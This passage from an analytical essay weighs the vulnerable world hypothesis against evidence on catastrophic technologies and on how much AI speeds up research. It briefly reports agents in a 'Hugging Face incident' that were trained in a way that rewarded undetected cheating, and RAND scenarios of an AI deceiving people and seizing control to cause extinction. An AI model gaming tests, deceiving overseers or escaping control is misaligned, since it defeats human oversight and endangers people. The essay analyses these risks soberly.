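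Kapoor defends this approach in a 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, arguing that nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. If someone leaks a model that governments were trying to contain, for example, a water company with good backups can still supply water.

Stephen Downes, commenting on the follow-up, quotes its description of "extraordinary" interventions as tending to restrict people because of harms that have not yet happened, limit the liberty of people who are not directly responsible, and bypass normal government processes. The main objection Kapoor considers is that resilience requires many more people and organisations to act. He acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to pay for it, and warns that if they continue to neglect it, they may have to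 adopt harsher, less effective measures.

Resilience is compatible with the vulnerable world hypothesis, since an affordable defence can remove a vulnerability. Bostrom himself thinks it might be prudent to begin with limited measures, such as monitoring disease outbreaks and improving air filters. The disagreement is about dangers from which society could not recover. Preparing to recover makes sense for a cyberattack, but if a single release of a pathogen could kill billions despite every available defence, the only protection would be to prevent its release.

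### Missing pathways

Critics also complain that warnings about catastrophe leave out the steps that would lead to one. Hanson noted in 2018 that many people in the technology industry believed small groups were becoming able to do more damage, with anything from guns and germs to computer hacking. He was sceptical because he had not seen data showing such a trend for any of these harms.

Hanson quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone 200 or 2,000 years earlier. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, whose index of weapon lethality through history rises faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But nuclear weapons are about as lethal per dollar as the AK-47 rifle, and heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage small groups could do.

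If centuries of discovery have not made individuals much deadlier, it is less obvious that AI would do so by speeding up discovery. However, the index covers only weapons that people have already built, and one new kind of weapon can break a trend, as nuclear weapons did in 1945. A self-spreading pathogen would not need a support team to carry it from city to city. The lack of a trend among small groups is also no reason to worry less about governments, which together had about 70,000 nuclear warheads at the peak of the Cold War.

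In a 2026 essay for Breakthrough Journal, two writers who have spent much of their careers disputing predictions of environmental doom apply the same scepticism to AI. They think AI can do harm, but that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit. They see little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face incident acted of their own volition. Training had rewarded cheating that went undetected, and OpenAI had then given the agents impossible tasks in a poorly secured environment with its usual safeguards turned off. They accuse people of extrapolating from such tests to superintelligent agents that cause chaos or catastrophe, without showing how one would lead to the other.

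One of the essay's targets is a 2025 study of extinction scenarios by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. RAND ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few warheads, but considered it plausible that an AI could cause extinction by secretly producing vast amounts of potent greenhouse gases. The essay asks why an AI able to take over so much industry in secret could not also make more warheads.

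They accept that a nuclear war might kill billions of people, and they conclude that people should worry about catastrophe rather than extinction. That conclusion is not an objection to the ordinary version of the vulnerable world hypothesis.

Critics can reasonably ask anyone who predicts a particular disaster how it would happen, but they have less reason to treat the lack of an answer as proof of safety, since nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make an atomic bomb. People who do know how a disaster could happen may also have good reason to keep quiet. Bostrom calls the danger of spreading true but harmful information an "information hazard". But secrecy leaves everyone else relying on experts whose claims they cannot check.

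### What survival so far shows

Bostrom says that humanity has avoided a black ball because "we have just been lucky". His critics can reply that black balls may not exist, or that people may be better at managing dangerous inventions than he thinks. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, which Bostrom himself credits partly to treaties and nonproliferation efforts. In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, an interview with Richard Hanania, Hanson says that the main response to predictions of AI doom is to ask how unusual such an event would be compared with the past.

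The Cold War shows how hard it is to interpret this record. Bostrom cites an estimate, based on a set of near misses, that the United States and the Soviet Union had less than a 50 per cent chance of avoiding nuclear war. President Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at between a third and a half. But other scholars, including Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, think the danger was always very low.

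The world's survival is only moderate evidence for the second view. Suppose one theory gave the world a 99 per cent chance of avoiding nuclear war and another gave it 50 per cent. If war is avoided, someone who had considered the theories equally likely should consider the 99 per cent theory about twice as likely as the other, which leaves the other with about a one in three chance of being correct.

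The same is true of invention in general. Suppose people have drawn *n* balls without finding a black one, and that they began by considering every proportion of black balls equally likely. The chance that the next *n* balls are also safe is then (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1), which is just over one half however large *n* is. Someone who began by thinking that black balls were very rare would be more optimistic. But the record alone provides little reassurance about doubling the number of inventions, which AI might bring about much sooner.

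This calculation assumes that future balls resemble past ones, and Nielsen gives a reason to doubt that assumption. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Fire would be almost unknown there, and the inhabitants could live safely for ages without suspecting any danger. Once they understood enough chemistry, one of them could easily start a fire that spread across the sand and burned everything in its path. Their long history of safety would have been evidence only that nobody had yet understood how to start such a fire.

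Nielsen disagrees with people who argue that if some arrangement of ordinary matter could destroy the world, it would already have formed by chance. He replies that even water molecules have so many possible arrangements that billions of years of random motion have produced only a tiny fraction of them. Someone who understands the subject can search directly for a dangerous one. AI could make such searches much more effective, so the past may be the least reliable guide in the case that worries him.

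The historical record is also subject to a selection effect, since nobody would be alive to report a technology that had killed everyone. This effect does not apply to most of what Bostrom means by devastation, because if an invention had killed 15 per cent of humanity, the survivors would have known about it. The absence of such an event is therefore evidence about catastrophes short of extinction, though not about kinds of technology that nobody has tried.

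Tabarrok notes that statistics cannot settle the Vulnerable World Hypothesis until people draw a black ball or empty the urn. This is a reason to concentrate on narrower claims rather than to assume that the world is safe, because the Friendly World Hypothesis is no easier to prove. People can measure how much AI speeds up research, whether it enables more people to do dangerous things, and how quickly defences improve, but those measurements would not show whether anything dangerous enough to be a black ball remains to be discovered.

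## Whether civilisation-destroying technologies remain to be found

Nobody can examine every possible invention, but people can examine the ones that already worry them. These include mirror bacteria, engineered pandemic pathogens, cheaper fissile material, atomically precise manufacturing, and technologies that would make a nuclear first strike safe. The evidence about them varies so much that it helps to sort it into three grades:

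- **Demonstrated hazard:** people have observed the harm, either in the world or in an experiment.
- **Reasoned extrapolation:** established science implies, step by step, that something nobody has yet made would be dangerous.
- **Bare possibility:** no known law of nature rules the danger out, but nobody can say how to get there from present knowledge.

Different steps in the case for a single candidate can have different grades of evidence. Nuclear explosions are a demonstrated hazard, for example, but a nuclear bomb that anyone could make at home is at most a bare possibility. A candidate's overall grade should be that of the step with the weakest evidence between present knowledge and devastation.

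### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. All known life builds its DNA and RNA from "right-handed" units and its proteins from "left-handed" ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse all of these molecules. Evolution works in small steps and cannot reverse them all at once, so a mirror bacterium could not evolve from existing life and someone would have to build it.

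Creating mirror life once seemed attractive. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* describes how George Church and Ed Regis, in their book *Regenesis*, imagined it as a self-contained system that would not affect other organisms, with mirror microbes that industry could use without worrying about infections.

Church was later one of 38 scientists who warned against creating mirror life. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (*Science*, December 2024) that mirror bacteria could spread widely because natural organisms would have trouble interacting with them. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted the cutting that lets an immune system display fragments of an invader, and they did not reliably trigger antibodies. Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the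 skin, gut and lungs. The immune system normally clears them, but mirror bacteria might multiply instead.

Mirror bacteria would also have few natural enemies outside the body, because the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them and many predators might be unable to eat them. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Such infections could easily kill more than 15 per cent of the world's population, which is Bostrom's threshold, and the loss of crops might be enough to do so even if most people resisted infection. Medicines might protect some people, but nobody could deploy countermeasures throughout the world's ecosystems.

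Most of the 38 were sceptical at first, and some had long hoped to create mirror bacteria. They gave up that goal and recommended that nobody be allowed to pursue it, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerged that mirror life was safe. They did not abandon research on individual mirror molecules, which could make long-lasting drugs.

It is encouraging that scientists stopped working towards mirror bacteria before they had built anything dangerous, but they gave up fairly little by stopping. Mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, their foreseeable benefits were limited, and there were other ways to make the useful molecules. The example is weaker evidence about whether people would give up something profitable that already worked.

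Later reviewers have mostly agreed with the warning. In *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2026) applied their own test for risky experiments on pathogens. They asked whether the research was needed to protect humanity from a significant threat, whether suitable experts had weighed the benefits and risks, and whether researchers could minimise the risks. Experts were already discussing mirror organisms carefully, but the research failed the other two criteria. A maximum-security laboratory would be impractical for making large quantities of a drug, and even a remote chance of escape matters if the result could be extinction.

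According to MacKenzie, Black and Pal (2026), in *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards*, Germany's biological safety commission endorsed the recommendations in 2025, and the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers published a briefing on mirror life in March 2026. MacKenzie and his co-authors call mirror life a "low-likelihood but high-severity" threat and propose an optical test for it, because current disease-monitoring methods detect only natural molecules.

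The critics mostly question how bad the danger would be:

- Imperiale and Casadevall note that some ordinary bacteria have coatings made of mirror-form amino acids, and that these can provoke antibodies. The immune system would therefore not be completely defenceless, though they doubt that this response would be enough.
- They also suggest that mirror microbes might already exist unnoticed, since scientists cannot grow an estimated 99 per cent of microbes in the laboratory. If so, the rest of life may be able to cope with them. But they have no evidence of this, and a rare natural microbe would reveal little about the mirror image of a hardy, fast-growing one.
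- British scientific advisers have said that a mirror structure might make it harder for a bacterium to infect ordinary cells as well as helping it to hide, according to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language article.
- The review *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* complains that discussion has concentrated on the dangers, and describes how the bacteria would behave in laboratories and clinics as still uncertain.

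These doubts would be hard to resolve safely. Experts at a UK government meeting, whose notes MacKenzie and colleagues quote, thought that many of the risks would remain unknown unless someone created mirror life. Researchers can test how immune systems respond to individual mirror molecules, but a decisive experiment would require a mirror bacterium. The threat from mirror bacteria is therefore an extrapolation, though a fairly strong one because several of the steps rest on experiments.

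*Mirror life at the crossroads*, a report on symposia in Japan, estimates that building a mirror organism would take 10 to 30 years. *The story of mirror life* (2025) estimates 10 to 50, depending on how many of the steps turn out to be difficult. AI might shorten this by helping to design the parts and plan the work, and The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* describes AI and synthetic biology as bringing mirror life closer. Someone would still have to make and assemble the parts, which would be more complex than any biological engineering so far.

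### Engineered pandemic pathogens

An engineered pathogen would require much less new science, since nature already produces pandemics. To kill 15 per cent of humanity, a disease would have to kill 30 per cent of those infected if it infected half the world, or 75 per cent if it infected only a fifth.

Research on animals shows that people can make pathogens more dangerous. Nielsen cites scientists who, in the 2000s, accidentally created a form of mousepox that killed all the vaccinated mice it infected. Other researchers have made dangerous bird flu viruses able to spread between mammals, which set off a long dispute about whether anyone should do such experiments. Nielsen also points out that each trait people fear, such as rapid spread or high lethality, already exists in some virus.

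Lethality and transmissibility may be hard to combine, because a change that makes a virus more lethal might make it spread less well. Results in mice may also not carry over to people. People who hear of a very deadly disease will avoid one another, and governments will close borders, which would slow its spread. The hazard has been demonstrated, but devastation on the scale Bostrom describes is a reasoned extrapolation. It is a shorter extrapolation than the one for mirror bacteria, because it starts from organisms that exist.

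AI could help people understand how different changes to a pathogen affect it. RAND concluded in a 2025 study that recent progress in AI "has the potential to transform the design of synthetic pathogens", according to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk*. However, humans still directed and carried out the attack RAND outlined. Whether many more people could carry out such an attack with AI's help depends on practical skill as well as pathogen design.

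### Cheaper routes to fissile material

Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that he knew a way to make a bomb so simple that he did not want to describe it. After McPhee published a book about him, at least two people came up with plausible designs. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built one, and Nielsen suggests this is because fissile material is so hard to get. If that is right, a much easier way to make the material would remove the main remaining obstacle.

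Nuclear bombs can be cheap for a state that already has a nuclear industry. Nielsen calculates that an American B83 bomb cost about $8,000 per kilotonne in 2023 dollars. Anyone else would still need a factory, skilled workers and a supply of uranium, even if a new process cut the cost of enrichment by 90%. Such a process would probably help ambitious governments long before it helped lone attackers.

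Even if crude bombs became common, the deaths they caused directly might not reach Bostrom's threshold. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed perhaps 140,000 people by the end of 1945. Four hundred attacks that deadly would kill 56 million, less than 1 per cent of humanity. To reach the threshold, the attacks would have to cause economic collapse or the larger war that Nielsen fears.

The grade depends on how much easier uranium enrichment would become. Somewhat cheaper enrichment is a reasoned extrapolation, since companies are already interested in using lasers for it. A method that individuals could use is a bare possibility. AI might improve an industrial process by searching through designs, but the process would still need materials and equipment that inspectors can look for.

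### Atomically precise manufacturing

Atomically precise manufacturing would build objects by placing atoms or molecules exactly where a designer wants them. The engineer Eric Drexler popularised the idea in the 1980s. The fear is that small, cheap factories could turn out weapons in enormous numbers, or that tiny machines could copy themselves and spread out of control. Bostrom had this kind of nanotechnology in mind in 2003 when he argued for building a safe superintelligence first.

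Living cells are the best evidence that something like molecular manufacturing is possible, because they use molecular machines to assemble proteins. But cells work in water and with a limited range of materials, so they do not show that a general-purpose factory could make almost anything. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that no mechanical "fingers" could pick up and place individual atoms, as the idea seemed to require. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and he later argued that factories would not need machines that could survive and reproduce on their own. If so, the best-known danger, that such machines would spread out of control, would arise only if someone built them deliberately.

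Nobody has built such a factory, and nobody can reliably describe the steps from today's chemistry to a device that could devastate civilisation, so this candidate is only a possibility. It also depends on AI more than the other candidates do, since a superintelligence might find designs that human chemists have failed to find for decades, or might confirm that Smalley was right.

### A safe nuclear first strike

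A safe first strike has to be almost perfect. Suppose a country has 200 nuclear missiles and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is only 13 per cent. It rises to 82 per cent if the chance of destroying each missile is 99.9 per cent.

The chances of finding each submarine may not be independent, because a single breakthrough in detection could expose a whole fleet. But even if an AI could find every submarine and mobile launcher, the attacker would still have to overwhelm the silos and stop the other side from launching as soon as it detected the attack. Nuclear weapons exist and individual submarines have been tracked, but the idea that such capabilities could be combined to disarm a major power is a reasoned extrapolation with many uncertain steps, even before allowing for the countermeasures that Fearon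 expects.

A successful strike might also fall short of Bostrom's threshold, since the United States and Russia together contain only about 6 per cent of the world's people. Smoke blocking out sunlight, or the collapse of trade, would have to cause much of the damage elsewhere. A failed strike might be worse than a successful one, because it would start a full nuclear war.

### RAND's test of extinction

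RAND's 2025 study tried to work out how AI could kill everybody. Michael Vermeer, who led it, describes the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and his colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They considered only whether AI could cause human extinction, leaving aside whether it would try.

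They examined three familiar threats:

- **Nuclear war.** The nine nuclear states have more than 12,000 warheads. RAND concluded that using them all would be cataclysmic but would probably leave survivors, because people live in so many places.
- **Pathogens.** A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. An AI would therefore have to find and kill isolated communities as well. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), RAND could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but did not rule it out.
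- **Deliberate heating of the planet.** Carbon dioxide would not be enough, because some people could move towards the poles. But a few hundred megatonnes of much more potent gases could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. RAND called this a true extinction threat, although it was unclear how AI would contribute to it.

RAND judged that an AI could cause human extinction only if it had that objective, gained control of the necessary physical systems, persuaded or deceived people for long enough, and kept working after its human maintainers were dead. Vermeer thinks someone might create such an AI, perhaps unintentionally, but does not think this justifies stopping AI development and losing its benefits.

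Most of the study's reassurance does not apply to devastation as Bostrom defines it, because RAND deliberately excluded catastrophes short of extinction. If 4,000 survivors could rebuild the species, extinction would require killing all but one person in two million, whereas killing fewer than one in six would be enough to meet Bostrom's threshold.

The four requirements also matter less for a smaller disaster. If human attackers used AI to help devastate civilisation, they could supply the objective and do the physical work themselves, and they would not need an AI that could outlive them.

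Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objects that RAND left out loss of control. Once an AI ruled a society, it could order some people to kill others or have weapons made on a pretext, and it would not need to act quickly. The criticism is fair, since RAND considered only three methods, but it assumes that the AI has already gained control, which is the most disputed step.

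The clearest extinction threat in the study came from gases that already exist and that factories can make. Edward Geist, also of RAND, similarly says in The Debrief that today's nuclear arsenals probably could not cause extinction, but that a country could apparently build one that might. In both cases, the obstacles are the industrial scale required and the lack of anyone who wants to do it. The rapid industrial growth that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe would make that scale easier to reach, even if AI discovered nothing new.

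### Whether one candidate is enough

Faster research would be dangerous if just one of the technologies people have already thought of could destroy civilisation, even if AI found no new ones. Suppose mirror bacteria are as harmful as the warning suggests and are 10 to 30 years away at the present pace. If AI made this research five times faster, they would be two to six years away, and governments might not have agreed on effective laws by then.

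But a technology can be very dangerous without making devastation "extremely likely", which is what the vulnerable world hypothesis requires. Someone would have to make mirror bacteria despite the warnings, and at present nobody can and few people have a reason to. Mirror bacteria would fit the hypothesis much better if they became cheap enough for a small group to make, or if enough scientists persuaded themselves that their own version was safe.

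Several uncertain candidates can also pose a serious risk together. If each of the five independently had a one in ten chance of being a real black ball, the chance that at least one was real would be 41 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, and the true chances are probably linked, since good defences against one pathogen would help against others. Even so, a critic who finds each candidate unlikely has not shown that none of them is real.

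The case for strict controls on AI in general depends more on unidentified dangers than on known ones, which people can address directly. For mirror bacteria, they can refuse to fund the research and restrict the few components that only someone building the bacteria would need, while leaving most of biology and AI alone. They cannot write such a targeted rule for an invention they have not imagined. Anyone who wants to slow all advanced AI because of what it might discover therefore has to argue either that there are too many known dangers to handle separately, or that unknown ones are likely.

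The history of mirror life somewhat supports the second argument. Capable scientists spent years hoping to create mirror life, partly because they expected it to be isolated from other organisms. Many of them now consider it a threat to much of life on Earth. A few people had raised concerns earlier, but nobody had analysed them thoroughly. Other research goals could also be dangerous in ways that specialists have not noticed.

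However, one case does not show how common such cases are. Software engineers can be confident that a large new program contains undiscovered flaws because they have found flaws in so many earlier ones. Nobody has a comparable record of black balls. Unknown candidates therefore remain only a possibility, and how seriously to take them depends largely on how far AI could take research beyond what people would have discovered anyway.

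## Whether AI can speed up discovery that much

The fear that AI will find new dangers and the hope that it will find new defences both depend on AI being able to make research much faster. By late 2026 there was good evidence that it could do this in mathematics, where a computer can check an answer, but much less evidence in sciences that rely on experiments.

### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse forecast a century of progress within a decade by comparing two growth rates. The number of human researchers grows slowly, while AI research effort grows with the supply of chips and the efficiency of the software running on them. Once AI does about as much research as people do, total research effort starts to grow at roughly the AI rate.

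A rough calculation, using round numbers that are not MacAskill and Moorhouse's own, shows how high that rate would have to be. Suppose human research effort grows by 4 per cent a year, and call this year's effort 1. Over a hundred years, effort would add up to (1.04¹⁰⁰ − 1)/0.04, or about 1,240. To fit the same amount into ten years, total effort would have to grow about 2.05-fold every year.

This counts a thousand researchers working for one year as equal to one researcher working for a thousand years, which is too generous because researchers duplicate one another's work and some ideas have to come before others. If progress depended on the square root of the number of researchers, so that four times as many people achieved only twice as much, effort would have to grow about 2.95-fold a year. By the tenth year it would be more than 16,000 times its present level, compared with about 630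 times in the first case.

No human workforce could grow that fast, but software might. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year, before counting any extra chips. This figure measures training time rather than how much research a model can do, so it is only a rough guide. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), if AI did all AI research, efficiency improvements at their current pace would be enough to make the automated workforce 100 times larger.

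The acceleration could also be hard to foresee. If AI effort starts at 1 per cent of human effort and grows 2.05-fold a year, it takes between six and seven years to match human effort, and for most of that time it adds very little to the total.

The arithmetic is fairly robust, but it assumes that AI can do everything researchers do and that a shortage of researchers is what holds progress back. If AI can do only some of the work, adding more AI soon stops helping, because the rest still takes as long as before.

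### What faster thinking cannot shorten

Some of the clearest statements of these limits come from people who expect a great deal from AI. Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), argues that most people underestimate how much good AI could do. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. But he also thinks that extra intelligence eventually brings diminishing returns. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator based on his essay, lists five reasons:

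- Experiments take time.
- Some problems need data that nobody can produce instantly.
- Some systems are intrinsically complex.
- People may resist, or it may be impossible to take them out of the process.
- Physical laws set hard limits.

A clinical trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years, however clever its designers are. Physicists cannot analyse particle collisions until an accelerator has produced them.

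Cunningham and eight other economists describe similar limits within AI research, even though it happens almost entirely on computers. They list several things that could run short, including human labour, data, and computing power for experiments, for training, and for running the AI systems that do the research. They also point out that in traditional industries from farming to semiconductors, new ideas have become harder to find, so steady progress has required more and more research.

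A simple calculation shows how much one slow step can matter. If a share *f* of a project's time is laboratory work that AI cannot shorten, and AI makes everything else *k* times faster, the whole project goes 1/(*f* + (1 − *f*)/*k*) times faster:

| Share of time AI cannot shorten | Rest is 2× faster | Rest is 10× faster | Rest is 100× faster | Rest is instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.5× | 2.7× | 3.3× | 3.3× |
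| 10% | 1.8× | 5.3× | 9.2× | 10× |
| 1% | 2.0× | 9.2× | 50× | 100× |

If laboratory work takes up 30 per cent of a project's time and can't be sped up, even infinitely fast thinking makes the project only about 3.3 times faster. Compressing a century of progress into a decade requires a tenfold gain, so in any field that kept that pace, the work that can't be sped up would have to take less than 10 per cent of the time.

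However, these limits apply to how long one project takes, not to how many projects people can run at once. With ten times as many laboratories, researchers could run ten times as many projects, although someone would have to build and equip the laboratories. AI may also shorten the part of a project that seems fixed. If a laboratory can test 100 candidate molecules a month and one in 1,000 works, finding one that works takes about ten months on average. If AI chooses candidates so well that one in 50 works, the search takes about two weeks, even though each test takes as long as before. How scientists spend their time today therefore does not set a permanent limit on how much AI can speed up discovery.

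### Mathematics

Mathematics has no laboratory work, and computers can check many of its results, so if AI can't speed up discovery there, it probably can't do so anywhere. To have a result checked, someone writes the proof in a programming language called Lean, and the computer checks every step.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI systems on 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős problems, chose them from 652 open problems for their difficulty and interest. He included only problems whose solution by a person would deserve publication in a high-level journal. Each system had one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours and no internet access, and had to write a complete proof or disproof in Lean. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems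 (3 per cent).

Two months later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by October 29. OpenAI had solved many of the 17 in a single release of over 700 manuscripts. The count is not directly comparable to the earlier figure, because it includes any solution by anyone, at any cost. Still, mathematicians had left all 68 problems open, and a quarter of them were solved within about two months.

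That release came on October 6, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model that was not available to the public. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. If each family answers about one problem, the model succeeded about 9 per cent of the time. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the computing power behind the average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. If failed attempts used as much, each success took the equivalent of about 32 hours, which is still very little for a new theorem.

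OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix problems in proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

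At the end of November, about 42 per cent of the main results had proofs in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worried mainly about the results that did not yet have Lean proofs.

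Even when a proof passes in Lean, people still have to check that the formal statement means what the paper claims. OpenAI announced in September that the same model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean code did not match the written proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, but not the one in the paper.

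A sharper dispute concerns OpenAI's claim in October to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in a mathematically rigorous sense. The company called this part of another famous prize problem. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post, objects that the model proved a weak form of existence, which the official problem statement explicitly excludes unless the proof also establishes further properties. If the objection is right, the proof could be valid and still not show what OpenAI announced.

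Human checking is therefore becoming the slowest step. If each manuscript took a specialist two weeks to check, all 722 would take about 28 years of specialists' time. Some of the papers are also very hard to read. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems, and Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI garbage", according to Infobae.

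How original the results are is less clear. Mathematicians examined one that OpenAI had announced for Astra in August and found that its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, according to Scientific American. One of the people who wrote the 2019 paper still called the result creative. Combining known ideas may be enough to speed up research a great deal, since nobody can read the whole literature. But a result of this kind is weaker evidence that AI will find things people would never have found.

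OpenAI also controls most of the information about how the model did this. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Sutherland wants the company to publish the problems the model failed to solve, and that he advises treating claims that a single agent solved a problem in one attempt as unverified until others can use the model. But this doubt about the method does not affect a theorem that Lean has checked. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that the models are "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done".

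### Biology

Biologists had spent decades measuring the shapes of proteins before AlphaFold 2, AI's biggest success in biology so far, learned to predict them. Its developers could therefore train and test it on existing data and, as in mathematics, did not have to wait for a new experiment each time they changed the program.

Few biological questions come with a large amount of data already collected. In their test of DNA screening, for example, Wittmann and colleagues could easily generate protein designs with AI, but they could only estimate which of the proteins would have worked.

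The same difference applies to mirror bacteria. If 30 per cent of the work of building one were laboratory work that AI could not shorten, the estimate of 10 to 30 years would fall to three to nine at best. If the share were 70 per cent, which seems more likely for something so hard to build, it would still take seven to 21 years.

### Research without an answer key

AI agents' results are much less impressive on research questions that have no automatic test than in mathematics. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave each question to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credits for experiments, and full web access. The researchers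 who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would any conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. Most of the failures were failures of judgement:

- The agents proposed ideas much like those of the human authors, then dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets.
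- Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards.
- They obtained dozens of critical reviews from AI tools, which found many of the faults that the human graders later raised. They mostly responded by adding caveats.
- Both finished with hours to spare and more than half of their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software, and got similar results. This makes it less likely that the software around the model was to blame.

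Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew they were reading AI-written work, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Two of the researchers, Kapoor and Narayanan, had already argued that AI will change the world slowly, although Kirgis and colleagues released the reviews so that others could judge. Newer models have also appeared since. The study is therefore good evidence about what agents could do in mid-2026, but fairly poor evidence about what they will be able to do in 2028.

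Kirgis and colleagues list several other tests in which agents beat human experts at AI research tasks with a numerical score, such as making a small language model train faster. The same kind of system does well when it can measure its progress with a score, but badly when it has to decide for itself what counts as a good answer.

### Whether AI research speeds itself up

AI could become much better at open-ended research if it accelerated its own development. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this would produce a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps getting faster even if the number of human researchers, the supply of chips and other outside inputs stay the same.

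The baseline model contains two feedback loops. Past discoveries affect how easy it is to make new ones, and better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps to improve the algorithms. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1 per cent. Progress accelerates by itself if *a* + *bc* is greater than 1, where *a* is the effect of existing algorithms on the pace of new improvements, *b* is the effect of algorithms on AI capability, and *c* is the effect of capability on the pace of improvement.

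Suppose *a* is 0.4 and *b* is 0.5. If *c* is 0.8, the total is 0.8, and without more people or chips the growth rate gradually falls. If *c* rises to 1.4, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates. So AI can contribute a great deal to its own improvement without starting an explosion, but a moderate increase in how useful it is to researchers can be enough to start one. Even full automation of AI research would not guarantee an explosion if new ideas became hard enough to find.

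To compare this with real data, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one scale. They estimate that acceleration can sustain itself only if each extra point raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that the increase has been around 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, research productivity doubles about every eight points, compared with every five at 15 per cent.

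The feedback is not yet strong enough on these figures, but Cunningham and colleagues call the estimate a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say the return has been rising. Two of them write in a research note for METR that they do not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. This is a reason not to assume that the failures Kirgis and colleagues found are permanent.

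Even if AI does speed up discovery, the speedup might be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between the abilities an AI needs to improve algorithms and the broader abilities that matter in the rest of the economy. AI systems could become extremely good at raising scores in AI research without becoming much better at running a chemistry laboratory. Most of the discoveries that people fear would then arrive more slowly than one would expect from the pace of progress in AI.

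### From cheap checking to slow experiments

Success in mathematics does not carry over easily to experimental science, because frequent failure matters less when answers can be checked quickly. If OpenAI's model solved about 9 per cent of the problems it tried, it needed about 11 attempts for each success. That hardly matters when an attempt takes hours. If each attempt were a three-month experiment, running 11 in a row would take almost three years, and running them at once would require 11 times as much equipment.

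Checking also helps developers build better systems. They can automatically reward a model millions of times for correct proofs, but they cannot do this for vaccines that have to go through trials. Experimental fields may therefore lag both because experiments are slow and because AI gets less practice at choosing good ones. Accurate simulations would reduce both problems, but researchers first need enough measurements to know that a simulation is accurate.

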